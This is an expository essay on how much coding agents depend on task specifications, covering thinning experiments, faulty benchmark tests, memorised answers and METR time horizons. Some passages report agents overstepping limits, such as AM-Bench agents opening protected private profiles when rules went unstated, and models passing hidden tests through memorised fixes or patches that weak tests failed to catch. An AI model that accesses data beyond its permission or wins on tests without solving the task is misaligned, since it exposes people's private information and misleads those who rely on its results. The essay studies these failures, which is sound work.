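A detail the agent supplies can sometimes be traced to its source. The company behind tldraw asked six models about its library, and five of them used functions it had removed years earlier. The company says an assistant that writes one of these functions "learned tldraw in 2023." The models were repeating a convention documented before the library changed.

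The people who wrote the training data shouldn't get all the credit that would otherwise go to the agent. They described how Next.js behaves, but none of them wrote Faulkner's version. How often a tool appears in the training data doesn't fully determine whether an agent chooses it, either. When Fable 5 writes its own cache instead of using Redis, the usual product, it always names Redis as a possible replacement. Edwin Ong, in *How AI coding agents choose your stack*, attributes such choices to a mix of training data, the project's environment, vendor influence and the user's settings. The companies that train the models also shape their habits. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at unstated formatting requirements because developers built those habits in after the initial training.

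Harness makers also write much of what the model reads. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the full text that several coding agents send to their models and found that the user's request made up less than 0.1% of it. In Claude Code, descriptions of 20 tools took up 57,346 of 74,078 characters. The user's share was so small partly because the test request was very short (0.1% of that text is only 74 characters). Much of the rest is instructions for using tools and communicating, which help with any job but don't include what this user wants.

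Human programmers also learn from other people's documentation, and few would credit a tutorial's writer with every program its readers go on to write. But those readers used to report bugs, and some of them bought things. Fable 5's most frequent choice for styling web pages was a toolkit called Tailwind. Its founder, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that Tailwind was more popular than ever. He added, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. The documentation was the only place people learned about the company's paid products. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that Wathan laid off three-quarters of his engineers and blamed AI.

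One company's losses could have other causes, but *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect more of them. In its economic model, agents make it easier to build on open-source software but reduce the contact with users through which many maintainers earn their living. If that contact is maintainers' only source of income, wider use of agents leads fewer people to start and share projects. The quality of available software falls, and people are worse off overall despite being more productive. This result depends on how maintainers are paid, and the paper concludes that payment would have to change greatly to sustain open source at its present scale. Otherwise, future agents would have fewer well-documented projects to learn from and fewer test suites to reuse.

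## What happens to success when the specification is thinned

Thinning a specification means removing parts of it while keeping the task and its grading the same. This is the most direct test of how much an agent depends on what people tell it. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, with results ranging from no measurable loss of success to complete failure. The results differed mostly because agents could find the missing information elsewhere in some experiments but not in others, and partly because researchers ran and graded the tests differently.

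### Requests as short as real ones

Developers usually give an agent much less information than a SWE-bench issue contains. *RealSWE* measured the difference using SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. It took the first request from each session, discarded text that a tool or another model had written, and kept 718 prompts. A language model then sorted the contents of each prompt by type. For bugs, the types were the observed failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the failure, details of the computing environment, and anything else. For new features, they were the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else.

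In 88% of the prompts, the developer gave only the failure or the feature, sometimes with a little extra such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in two widely used SWE-bench successors. Developers stated the desired behaviour in 5.4% of the real bug requests, compared with 73.5% of the benchmark ones. These figures cover only opening messages, so they understate what developers supply over a whole session.

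The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), by Spandan Garg, Benjamin Steenhoek and Yufan Huang, rewrote benchmark issues to resemble real requests. According to *RealSWE*, this rewriting changed several properties at once, making it hard to tell whether missing information or informal wording caused a change in the score. *RealSWE* varied them separately. Its researchers chose 381 tasks whose issues included every type of information and divided the text by type without rewriting it. They then had a model rephrase the text casually, leaving code and error messages unchanged, so that they could assemble any combination of the pieces. One of the shortest resulting requests was to add a "skip-checks" option to a command in Django, a framework for building websites.

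Seven models attempted each task three times in the same simple harness. Requests with realistic content and wording lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.4 percentage points on average, or about 14% in relative terms. Every model lost between 4.0 and 8.0 points. The average loss was 9.1 points for bugs and 3.7 for features.

With four of the models, the researchers then removed one type of information at a time. Casual wording on its own made no consistent difference. For bugs, removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered success by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0, and the drop was similar for all four models. For features, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was 7.1 for one model and at most 2.8 for the others.

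An agent can often do without steps to reproduce a failure or a description of the environment, because it can reproduce the failure and inspect the environment itself. A missing description of the desired behaviour is harder to replace. One task concerns an error that appears when a glossary contains the same term with different capital letters. An agent could stop the error either by treating the two spellings as separate terms or by merging them. A separate description of the desired behaviour is less necessary in a feature request, because describing the feature already describes that behaviour.

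### A thinner specification can mean more work for the agent

Smékal cut full specifications of 563 to 938 tokens (words or pieces of words) to short user stories of 109 to 149 tokens. This raised costs by 29.7%, but Smékal found no clear effect on success. The estimated change in the success rate was −1.9 points, with a 90% credible interval from −7.4 to +3.6. The interval includes a loss of 6.4 points, so the two studies are compatible.

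The short versions also kept the information that mattered most in the other study. One task was to stop xarray, a data-analysis library, from changing the number format of some data when a user rearranges it. The short specification left out most of the supporting detail, but it kept the requirement to preserve the format and the suggestion to compare it before and after, so the agent could still identify a correct result.

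The increase in steps varied greatly between tasks, from 13% on one to 115% on another. It also depended on how much the model reasoned before acting. Removing the concrete examples added 20.1% to the number of steps when Smékal set the model to think briefly, but only 2.1% at the maximum setting. His explanation is that a model can work out some missing details by reasoning, and that at the maximum setting it reasons at length whatever the specification contains. When the agent works out missing details, it does work that the writer skipped. This is often a good trade for the delegator, provided the agent has enough information to reason from.

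### Missing goals and misleading sources

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues removed information that the agent often could not recover. They adapted 48 tasks, including transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and repairing software, from two existing benchmarks. Each task had a full version and six thinner ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, with three attempts per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3.

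A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and followed the rules. The graders always used the full specification, whatever the agent had received. The last two columns of this table concern clarification.

| Specification | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Agent asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
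| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The low success with a missing goal is unsurprising. In the line-counting task, an agent can't learn from studying the file that someone wants its lines counted. In 80.0% of runs with a missing goal, the agent broke no rules but didn't complete the task.

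The successes that remained were also unreliable. With a full specification, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts 85.0% of the time, and in all three 67.0% of the time. When the goal was missing, these figures fell to 23.8% and 3.4%. Someone who gets a good result from a very vague request therefore has little reason to expect the same result next time.

Agents searched for the missing context. They used about 181,000 tokens per run when the context was ambiguous, compared with 107,000 for the full version. But AM-Bench deliberately includes plausible wrong sources. In a task to prepare a sales report, for example, the agent can access the right data, an adjacent dataset and an archive. Huang and colleagues examined one pairing of model and harness in detail and found that it consulted misleading sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context. An ordinary repository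 also contains outdated or irrelevant material, but nobody put it there to mislead the agent.

The loss in the sales task may have another cause. The full request includes a filled-in example summary with sales totals for three regions. If those totals are correct, the full request contained part of the answer, and the thinner versions removed that along with the context.

Losses were even greater when agents had to build new software for a client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Given only the incomplete request and the starting files, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%. With the full requirements, they completed 75% and 71%. Much of the missing information was about how a particular client wanted the software to behave, which an agent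 can't work out from general knowledge of software. When the agents could first question a simulated client, they completed 49% and 39%.

### Breaking rules that nobody stated

When AM-Bench's tasks omitted the rules, agents succeeded in no runs, because every completed run broke at least one rule. The same agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the request stated the rules, so the failures don't show that agents are reckless.

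The thinner version sometimes also encouraged the violation. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that opening them exposes private information and isn't necessary for the task. In the version without constraints, Huang and colleagues removed the prohibition and the warnings, and told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that followed this instruction would break the hidden rule. Their method for writing these versions allowed such guidance in other tasks too. The 0% therefore measures what happens when a delegator has a rule in mind, doesn't mention it, and may even encourage the agent to break it. It doesn't show that agents would break every unstated rule, including ones that common sense suggests.

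The ambiguous version is a fairer test of judgement. In the scheduling task, its instructions still barred the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions presented the protected profile and packet as part of preparing the final submission. Across all tasks, agents complied with ambiguous constraints in 46.6% of runs. A new employee might also retrieve the protected material, since the tool descriptions suggested that access was normal.

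Missing constraints are still dangerous for a delegator, because the finished work may not reveal the problem. In a task to summarise access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve identical reports across two harnesses, some from full specifications and some from ambiguous ones. It broke the rules in five of those runs. The manager in the customer list example would have the same problem if her one-line request led an agent to query the live database. She would receive a correct spreadsheet, and might have to learn from someone else that the query had slowed the shop.

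### How much could questions recover?

AM-Bench never answered an agent's questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal counted as having failed. Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the specification was full. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *F* be the average success with the full specification. The estimated success of the run is then

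(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

When the goal was missing, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs, and 95.2% of those runs failed. The matching runs with full specifications succeeded 80.3% of the time, so answering the questions would rescue about 0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803 = 24.3% of all runs. After a small deduction for runs that had succeeded anyway, the gain is 24.1 points, which would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

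Success with a missing goal is higher than the 31.6% estimated for an ambiguous goal, although an ambiguous request contains more information. Agents often noticed when the goal was missing, but when it was vague they were more likely to pick an interpretation and continue. A delegator who can answer questions may therefore get better results from an obvious gap than from a vague phrase.

Questions would help much less with missing constraints. Agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs, and the estimated success rate was 3.2%. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule that nothing in the request suggests. These estimates assume an answer restores everything the specification left out, and they don't account for any rules the agent broke before asking. LHAW, another benchmark that removes information from long tasks, instead lets agents question a user while they work.

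### When the request leaves out the problem

A bug report tells an agent what is wrong, and producing one can take more skill than acting on it. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could work without one. They collected 200 web applications, each containing a real bug that its developers later fixed. They gave the agent the code, a running copy of the application, a browser, and a request that named only the area to examine.

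One request is to "find and fix issues" in how Focalboard, a project management tool, handles board sharing and membership. When one user shares a board with another, the board doesn't appear in the recipient's sidebar. The person who shared it sees nothing wrong, and seeing the fault takes nine steps and two accounts. Another agent then uses the repaired application in a browser to judge whether the bug is gone and nearby features still work.

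The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Yao and colleagues gave five of the other agents a description of each bug and the behaviour that should replace it. Their pass rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to between 96.0% and 96.5%.

The agents could recover this missing information by using the application, but they had to choose the right sequence of actions and then recognise the fault when it appeared. On average, they reached the relevant feature in 75.4% of runs, identified the faulty behaviour in 50.0%, and passed both final checks in 40.8%. The researchers inspected four agents' attempts at the Focalboard task, and all four had reached the recipient's empty sidebar. Two fixed it. GPT-6 Astra went on to look for other bugs, while Claude Opus 5 wrongly decided that the behaviour was intentional because the existing tests, which were part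 of its specification, didn't require the sidebar to change.

The agents also needed instructions on how to check the application. When Yao and colleagues stopped telling GLM-5.3 to test it in a browser, the agent used one on only 6 of the 200 tasks, and its pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%. Without the instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna used a browser on only 2 tasks, but its pass rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. Giving agents more time was less useful. In a trial with three agents on 40 tasks, raising the time limit from 20 to 40 minutes increased pass rates, but raising it further did not.

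The gap was even wider in *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which each run involves finding and fixing many bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs when it had to find them itself. It fixed 19.2% when the researchers told it which lines the real repairs had changed, but 75.3% when they gave it information from the original issue reports about what was going wrong.

A user's report might not help quite as much as the descriptions in SWEeper-Bench. The Focalboard description includes an instruction to put a shared board in the new member's default sidebar category, which is almost exactly the repair the developers made. A user would probably say only that the board hadn't appeared. An agent also gets no credit on the benchmark for fixing other real bugs in the same area. Someone who asked an agent to find and fix issues might be pleased with three other repairs, even if the agent missed the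 one the researchers chose.

### Why the losses differ so much

The next table compares the experiments by the percentage of the original success rate that remained after thinning. If an agent solved 80% of tasks with the full specification and 40% with the thinner one, it kept 50% of its success. These percentages don't measure how much of the success was due to the agent and how much to the specification's writer.

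| Experiment | What the thinner version left out | Success kept | Where the agent could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smékal | All but a title and user story | About 98% | The story and the code |
| *RealSWE* | Most details beyond the failure or feature | 86% | Mostly the code |
| Yao and colleagues, five agents | The description of the bug | 46% | The running application |
| Huang and colleagues | Context | 25% | The right source, among misleading ones |
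| Huang and colleagues | Goal | 16% | Stray hints, if any |
| Li and colleagues, two agents | Many of the client's requirements | 7–8% | The starting files, which were incomplete |
| *SWE-sweep*, GPT-5.6 Sol | The issue reports | 4% | The code, with many bugs to find |
| Huang and colleagues | Constraints | 0% | Nowhere reliable |

Agents' success rates generally fell less when the missing information was easy to recover. But SWE-sweep shows why information shouldn't be treated as simply available or unavailable. An agent fixed three-quarters of the bugs when given issue reports, but found and fixed almost none without help, even though the evidence of the bugs was in the code.

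How much success falls also depends on how hard the tasks are. Most of Smékal's tasks were too easy for thinning to reduce success much. Thinning also can't lower success on tasks that the agent fails even with every detail. *RealSWE* considered using tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, but DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19 suitable ones even from the original text. Including them would have made specifications look less important than they are on tasks the model can do.

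Limits on time or steps can make thinning look more harmful than it is, because slow runs that would have succeeded are counted as failures. Smékal first limited every run to 60 steps, which mainly cut off runs with thin specifications because they took longer. When he raised the limit to 120 steps and reran the 112 runs that had been cut off, 108 succeeded.

AM-Bench allowed only 300 seconds per run, but this seems to have mattered less. When Huang and colleagues excluded runs that timed out, success was 79.2% with the full specification and 13.2% with the goal missing, so the gap barely changed. The limit may have distorted comparisons between models more, because with thinner specifications DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out in 17.5% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 0.1%.

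Grading is a harder problem, because graders may check details that the thinner specification no longer mentions. In AM-Bench, an agent could produce the right file and still fail by skipping a required step. In SWE-Clar, the tests depend on how the program starts, what input it takes and what it returns, so an agent that can't ask the client may build something useful that doesn't work with the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports the same problem for bug fixes and features. Without the human-written requirements and the interface description, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse, partly because the tests rejected valid solutions that differed from the expected one. RealSWE avoided some of this by keeping the interface description available in every version of a task, which probably helped limit the drop in success.

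Whether such grading is fair depends on which detail was left out. Someone delegating real work also judges the result by standards she never wrote down, such as the rule that a refunded invoice doesn't count. An agent that misses that rule gives her the wrong list. But she is unlikely to care what the agent names an internal function. When a hidden test fails because of such a name, the experiment overstates how much she would have lost by writing a shorter specification.

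### Which models, and would newer ones do better?

Thinning the specification also changes which agent ranks highest. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full specifications, at about 84% and 82%. Averaged over the six thinner versions, they fell to 17.0% and 13.6%, behind the other three models. DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with full specifications but first when the goal was missing. A company that chooses its agent using well-specified tests could therefore pick a poor one if its staff write less complete requests.

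The harness affected the results almost as unpredictably. In a harness called NanoBot, GLM-5.3 had the highest average success of all 20 pairings, at 30.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest, at 4.9%. Another harness, NullClaw, had lower observed success than Codex, but Huang and colleagues estimated that its success with answers would be higher, at 36.0% compared with 29.6%. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with about 10% in the other harnesses.

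The changes were smaller in *RealSWE*, where Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second when the requests were realistic. It overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. The study's other models were MiMo V2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M3. None of the seven was among the strongest available. Smékal tested only Kimi K3, so his results may be specific to that model.

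Most of the models in these experiments are weaker than the best models now available. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in 26.6% and 23.4% of runs, and no other model exceeded 8.6%. Gemini 4 Argon also scored higher than both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on one coding benchmark, according to developers' published scores listed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). None of the thinning experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

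The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models cope better with thin specifications. It passed 56.5% of the SWEeper-Bench tasks without a description of the bug, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.0%. In SWE-Clar, Astra completed 67% of the tasks after questioning the simulated client, and Sol completed 57%. Still, a better specification helped more than a better model in SWEeper-Bench. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than either, passed 96.0% of the tasks when given a description of the bug. In SWE-Clar, Luna completed 75% with the full requirements, more than Astra's 67% from asking questions, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

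## What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score leaves out the work of writing and checking the tasks. People make mistakes in that work, some of which cause an agent to fail a task it did correctly or pass one it got wrong, and the same score can include both kinds of error.

### Screening SWE-bench by hand

In 2024, OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, asking mainly whether each issue left out too much for the task to be fair and whether the hidden tests would reject valid fixes. The developers rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers gave a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another serious fault.

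The reviewers found serious gaps in 38.3% of the issues and potentially unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It admits that the filter was probably too strict, since one cautious reviewer could eliminate a task.

One unfair task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to retire the option, and the hidden test checks for a warning about this in the exact words they chose in a later discussion. An agent would fail if it made the option work, or if it retired the option but worded the warning differently.

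GPT-4o's best score roughly doubled after people screened out the tasks with the worst specifications, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but success also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing tasks that were nearly impossible.

### Four kinds of fault

The reviewers still missed many faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tasks are easy to fail, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the benchmark has only 500 tasks,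 so an agent that failed these 82 and passed all the others would score 83.6%. The top published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers had tried to prevent such faults by adding human-written requirements to the tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in the original repositories, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four types.

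Some tests are so strict that they reject good work over details the specification never mentioned. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, include data types in its diagrams. The developers' solution added a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests load that function by name. An agent that solved the problem without using that name would fail before the tests had checked anything. Overly strict tests were the most common fault in the February audit, affecting 35.5% of the 138 tasks.

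OpenAI classifies a request as underspecified if the hidden tests enforce requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. For example, a developer of SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three issues with the same function in a single pull request. The benchmark's request describes only one of them, a missing solution to an equation, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described issue correctly but fail on the other two.

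Tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. One SWE-Bench Pro task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so an agent could leave the old requirement in place and still pass them.

A request can also be misleading, either because it points to the wrong behaviour or because it contradicts the tests. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has a rule called "is not one of". Its developers mistakenly made the rule behave like "is one of" at first, and SWE-Bench Pro uses their tests from before the fix. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true", but the test requires "false", and an agent that follows the request fails. This example and the NodeBB one come from an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

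The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 65.9%, so at least 14.4 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Of these faults, only low coverage makes a task easier to pass, and it was the engineers' most common complaint in only 9.4% of the benchmark, so it can't account for all of those points. Unless the engineers were too quick to call tasks broken, the best agent also passed some tasks whose specifications should have made it fail.

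### Missing details that models remember

A model can pass such a task if it has already seen the answer. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and models may have read the developers' fixes during training. OpenAI first saw signs of this in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new option called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added an option of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

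OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models' recall of each task, with up to 15 turns of questions. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only the ID of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the request and the fix, including the exact line numbers.

In these cases the developers supplied the missing part of the specification through the training data. A model that has memorized edit_only can pass, while an equally skilled model that hasn't will probably fail. Someone who delegates work on her company's private code gets no such help, because the training data can't include decisions her colleagues haven't made yet.

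### Wrong answers that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong answers that SWE-bench Verified's tests had accepted. For each task, they had a language model write tests for code that was relevant to the developer's fix but that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model add subtle bugs to the fix. Whenever a buggy version still passed, the model wrote another test to catch it.

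The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. About one in five (2,184) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank from first to fifth. They examined 100 of the failed patches by hand and found that 47 contained logic errors. Another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones.

For example, one Django task involves giving a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, in case it is a number. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

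The stronger test is probably fair, because programmers commonly know that environment variables hold only text. But deriving tests from one developer's fix can easily produce unfair ones. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found that the new tests for 53 of them enforced peculiarities of the developer's fix, and they had to correct those tests. Even without these 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

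The researchers also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Agents had scored much lower on SWE-Bench Pro even with the original tests, so a hard benchmark can still have weak tests.

Even good tests don't check everything a project's maintainers care about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 code changes written by AI, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. It also gave them 47 merged changes by human developers. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

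The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted for how much their opinions vary by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their average test score.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. This is partly a problem with the specification, because issues rarely mention the standards maintainers use to judge a change, and the tests mostly don't check them. An agent has to pick them up from the surrounding code, as a new contributor would.

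METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind the best current ones.

One of METR's smaller results is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audits. The 31 AI changes that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. The most likely explanation is that the two groups looked at different failures. OpenAI focused on tasks that a fairly strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be common. METR's sample included older models, which would also have failed many tasks with sound tests.

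### What a fair task gives away

Adding the missing detail to the request can make an unfair task fair. SWE-Bench Pro's human-written requirements do this, but the audit of 100 tasks found that they often include far more than an agent needs to pass the tests, describing parts of the developers' own solution that the tests never check. An agent given these requirements has fewer decisions to make, so its score reflects less of its own judgement.

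A small experiment from 2026 shows why this is hard to avoid. A programmer who audits benchmarks asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, the program most developers use to record the history of their files. The result passed a set of simple tests, but a closer look revealed four possible problems. Two broke explicit instructions, so the programmer could fairly add tests for them. The third was a defensible design choice. The fourth was serious because the program could record and change files outside the project's folder, which the instructions hadn't ruled out.

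A test for this last problem would be too strict by the standards of the audits, because the agent would fail over something that wasn't in the task description. The programmer could make the test fair by adding a sentence to the description that forbids changes outside the folder. But then the agent would only have to follow an instruction, so the benchmark would no longer measure whether it could notice the danger. Leaving out both the test and the sentence would let a dangerous program pass.

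The omission mattered for a stronger model too. When the programmer ran GPT-5.2-Codex on the task with updated tests, it did better overall but allowed changes outside the folder in 75% of runs, though the number of runs was small.

The programmer advises benchmark makers to leave out details that would be obvious to a human developer and see what agents assume. This requires deciding which details are obvious. Few people would expect an agent to guess the name get_annotation, and most would expect a program like git to leave other folders alone, but many details fall in between. A benchmark that includes all of these in-between details in the request will overestimate how well agents do with ordinary requests, which *RealSWE* found to be much less detailed.

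### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress also depends on well-specified tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is likely to complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, which is often several times longer than the agent takes. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. One can write the curve as

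p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where p is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is a positive number that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, p is one half. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

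METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that software can check. People and agents generally get the same instructions, and neither group knows the project beforehand. This makes the comparison fair, but in most jobs people also rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR therefore likens a two-hour task to work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

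The human completion times also don't include the time spent writing the instructions. Suppose a job would take a freelancer two hours, but the manager needs an hour to explain it. If she could do the job herself in ninety minutes, an agent with a two-hour horizon saves her at most half an hour, minus the time she spends checking its work.

Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that METR's task suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses. The version METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above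 16 hours were unreliable.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

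METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

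The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. A complete specification for that task would be hard to write, because a researcher may not be able to explain what makes an evaluation useful until she sees one. But the models may also be bad at designing evaluations, and a better specification might not have helped.

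Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents contribute to the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that at 80% reliability, METR-style estimates of time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

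Missing context probably explains some of this gap, since nobody prepares a company's daily work as carefully as a benchmark. It is hard to tell how much, because Naam's METR-style estimates are converted from a different index of AI ability, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in subject and in how people judge success. To isolate the effect of the specification, someone would have to rewrite a sample of the companies' tasks as carefully as METR writes its own, then give both versions to the same agent.

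### Programs that serve as specifications

Agents have done some of their longest work on benchmarks that give them unusually complete specifications. In *MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. The agent gets the program itself, its documentation and example tests, which Epoch AI describes as a precise specification of how the new software should behave. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent passes only if its version produces exactly the right output on all of them. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent can't succeed by memorising answers.

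One of the programs is gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for biologists, with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, failing one obscure test out of 2,001. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Larger programs are still difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 led the full benchmark with 56% when it came out, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

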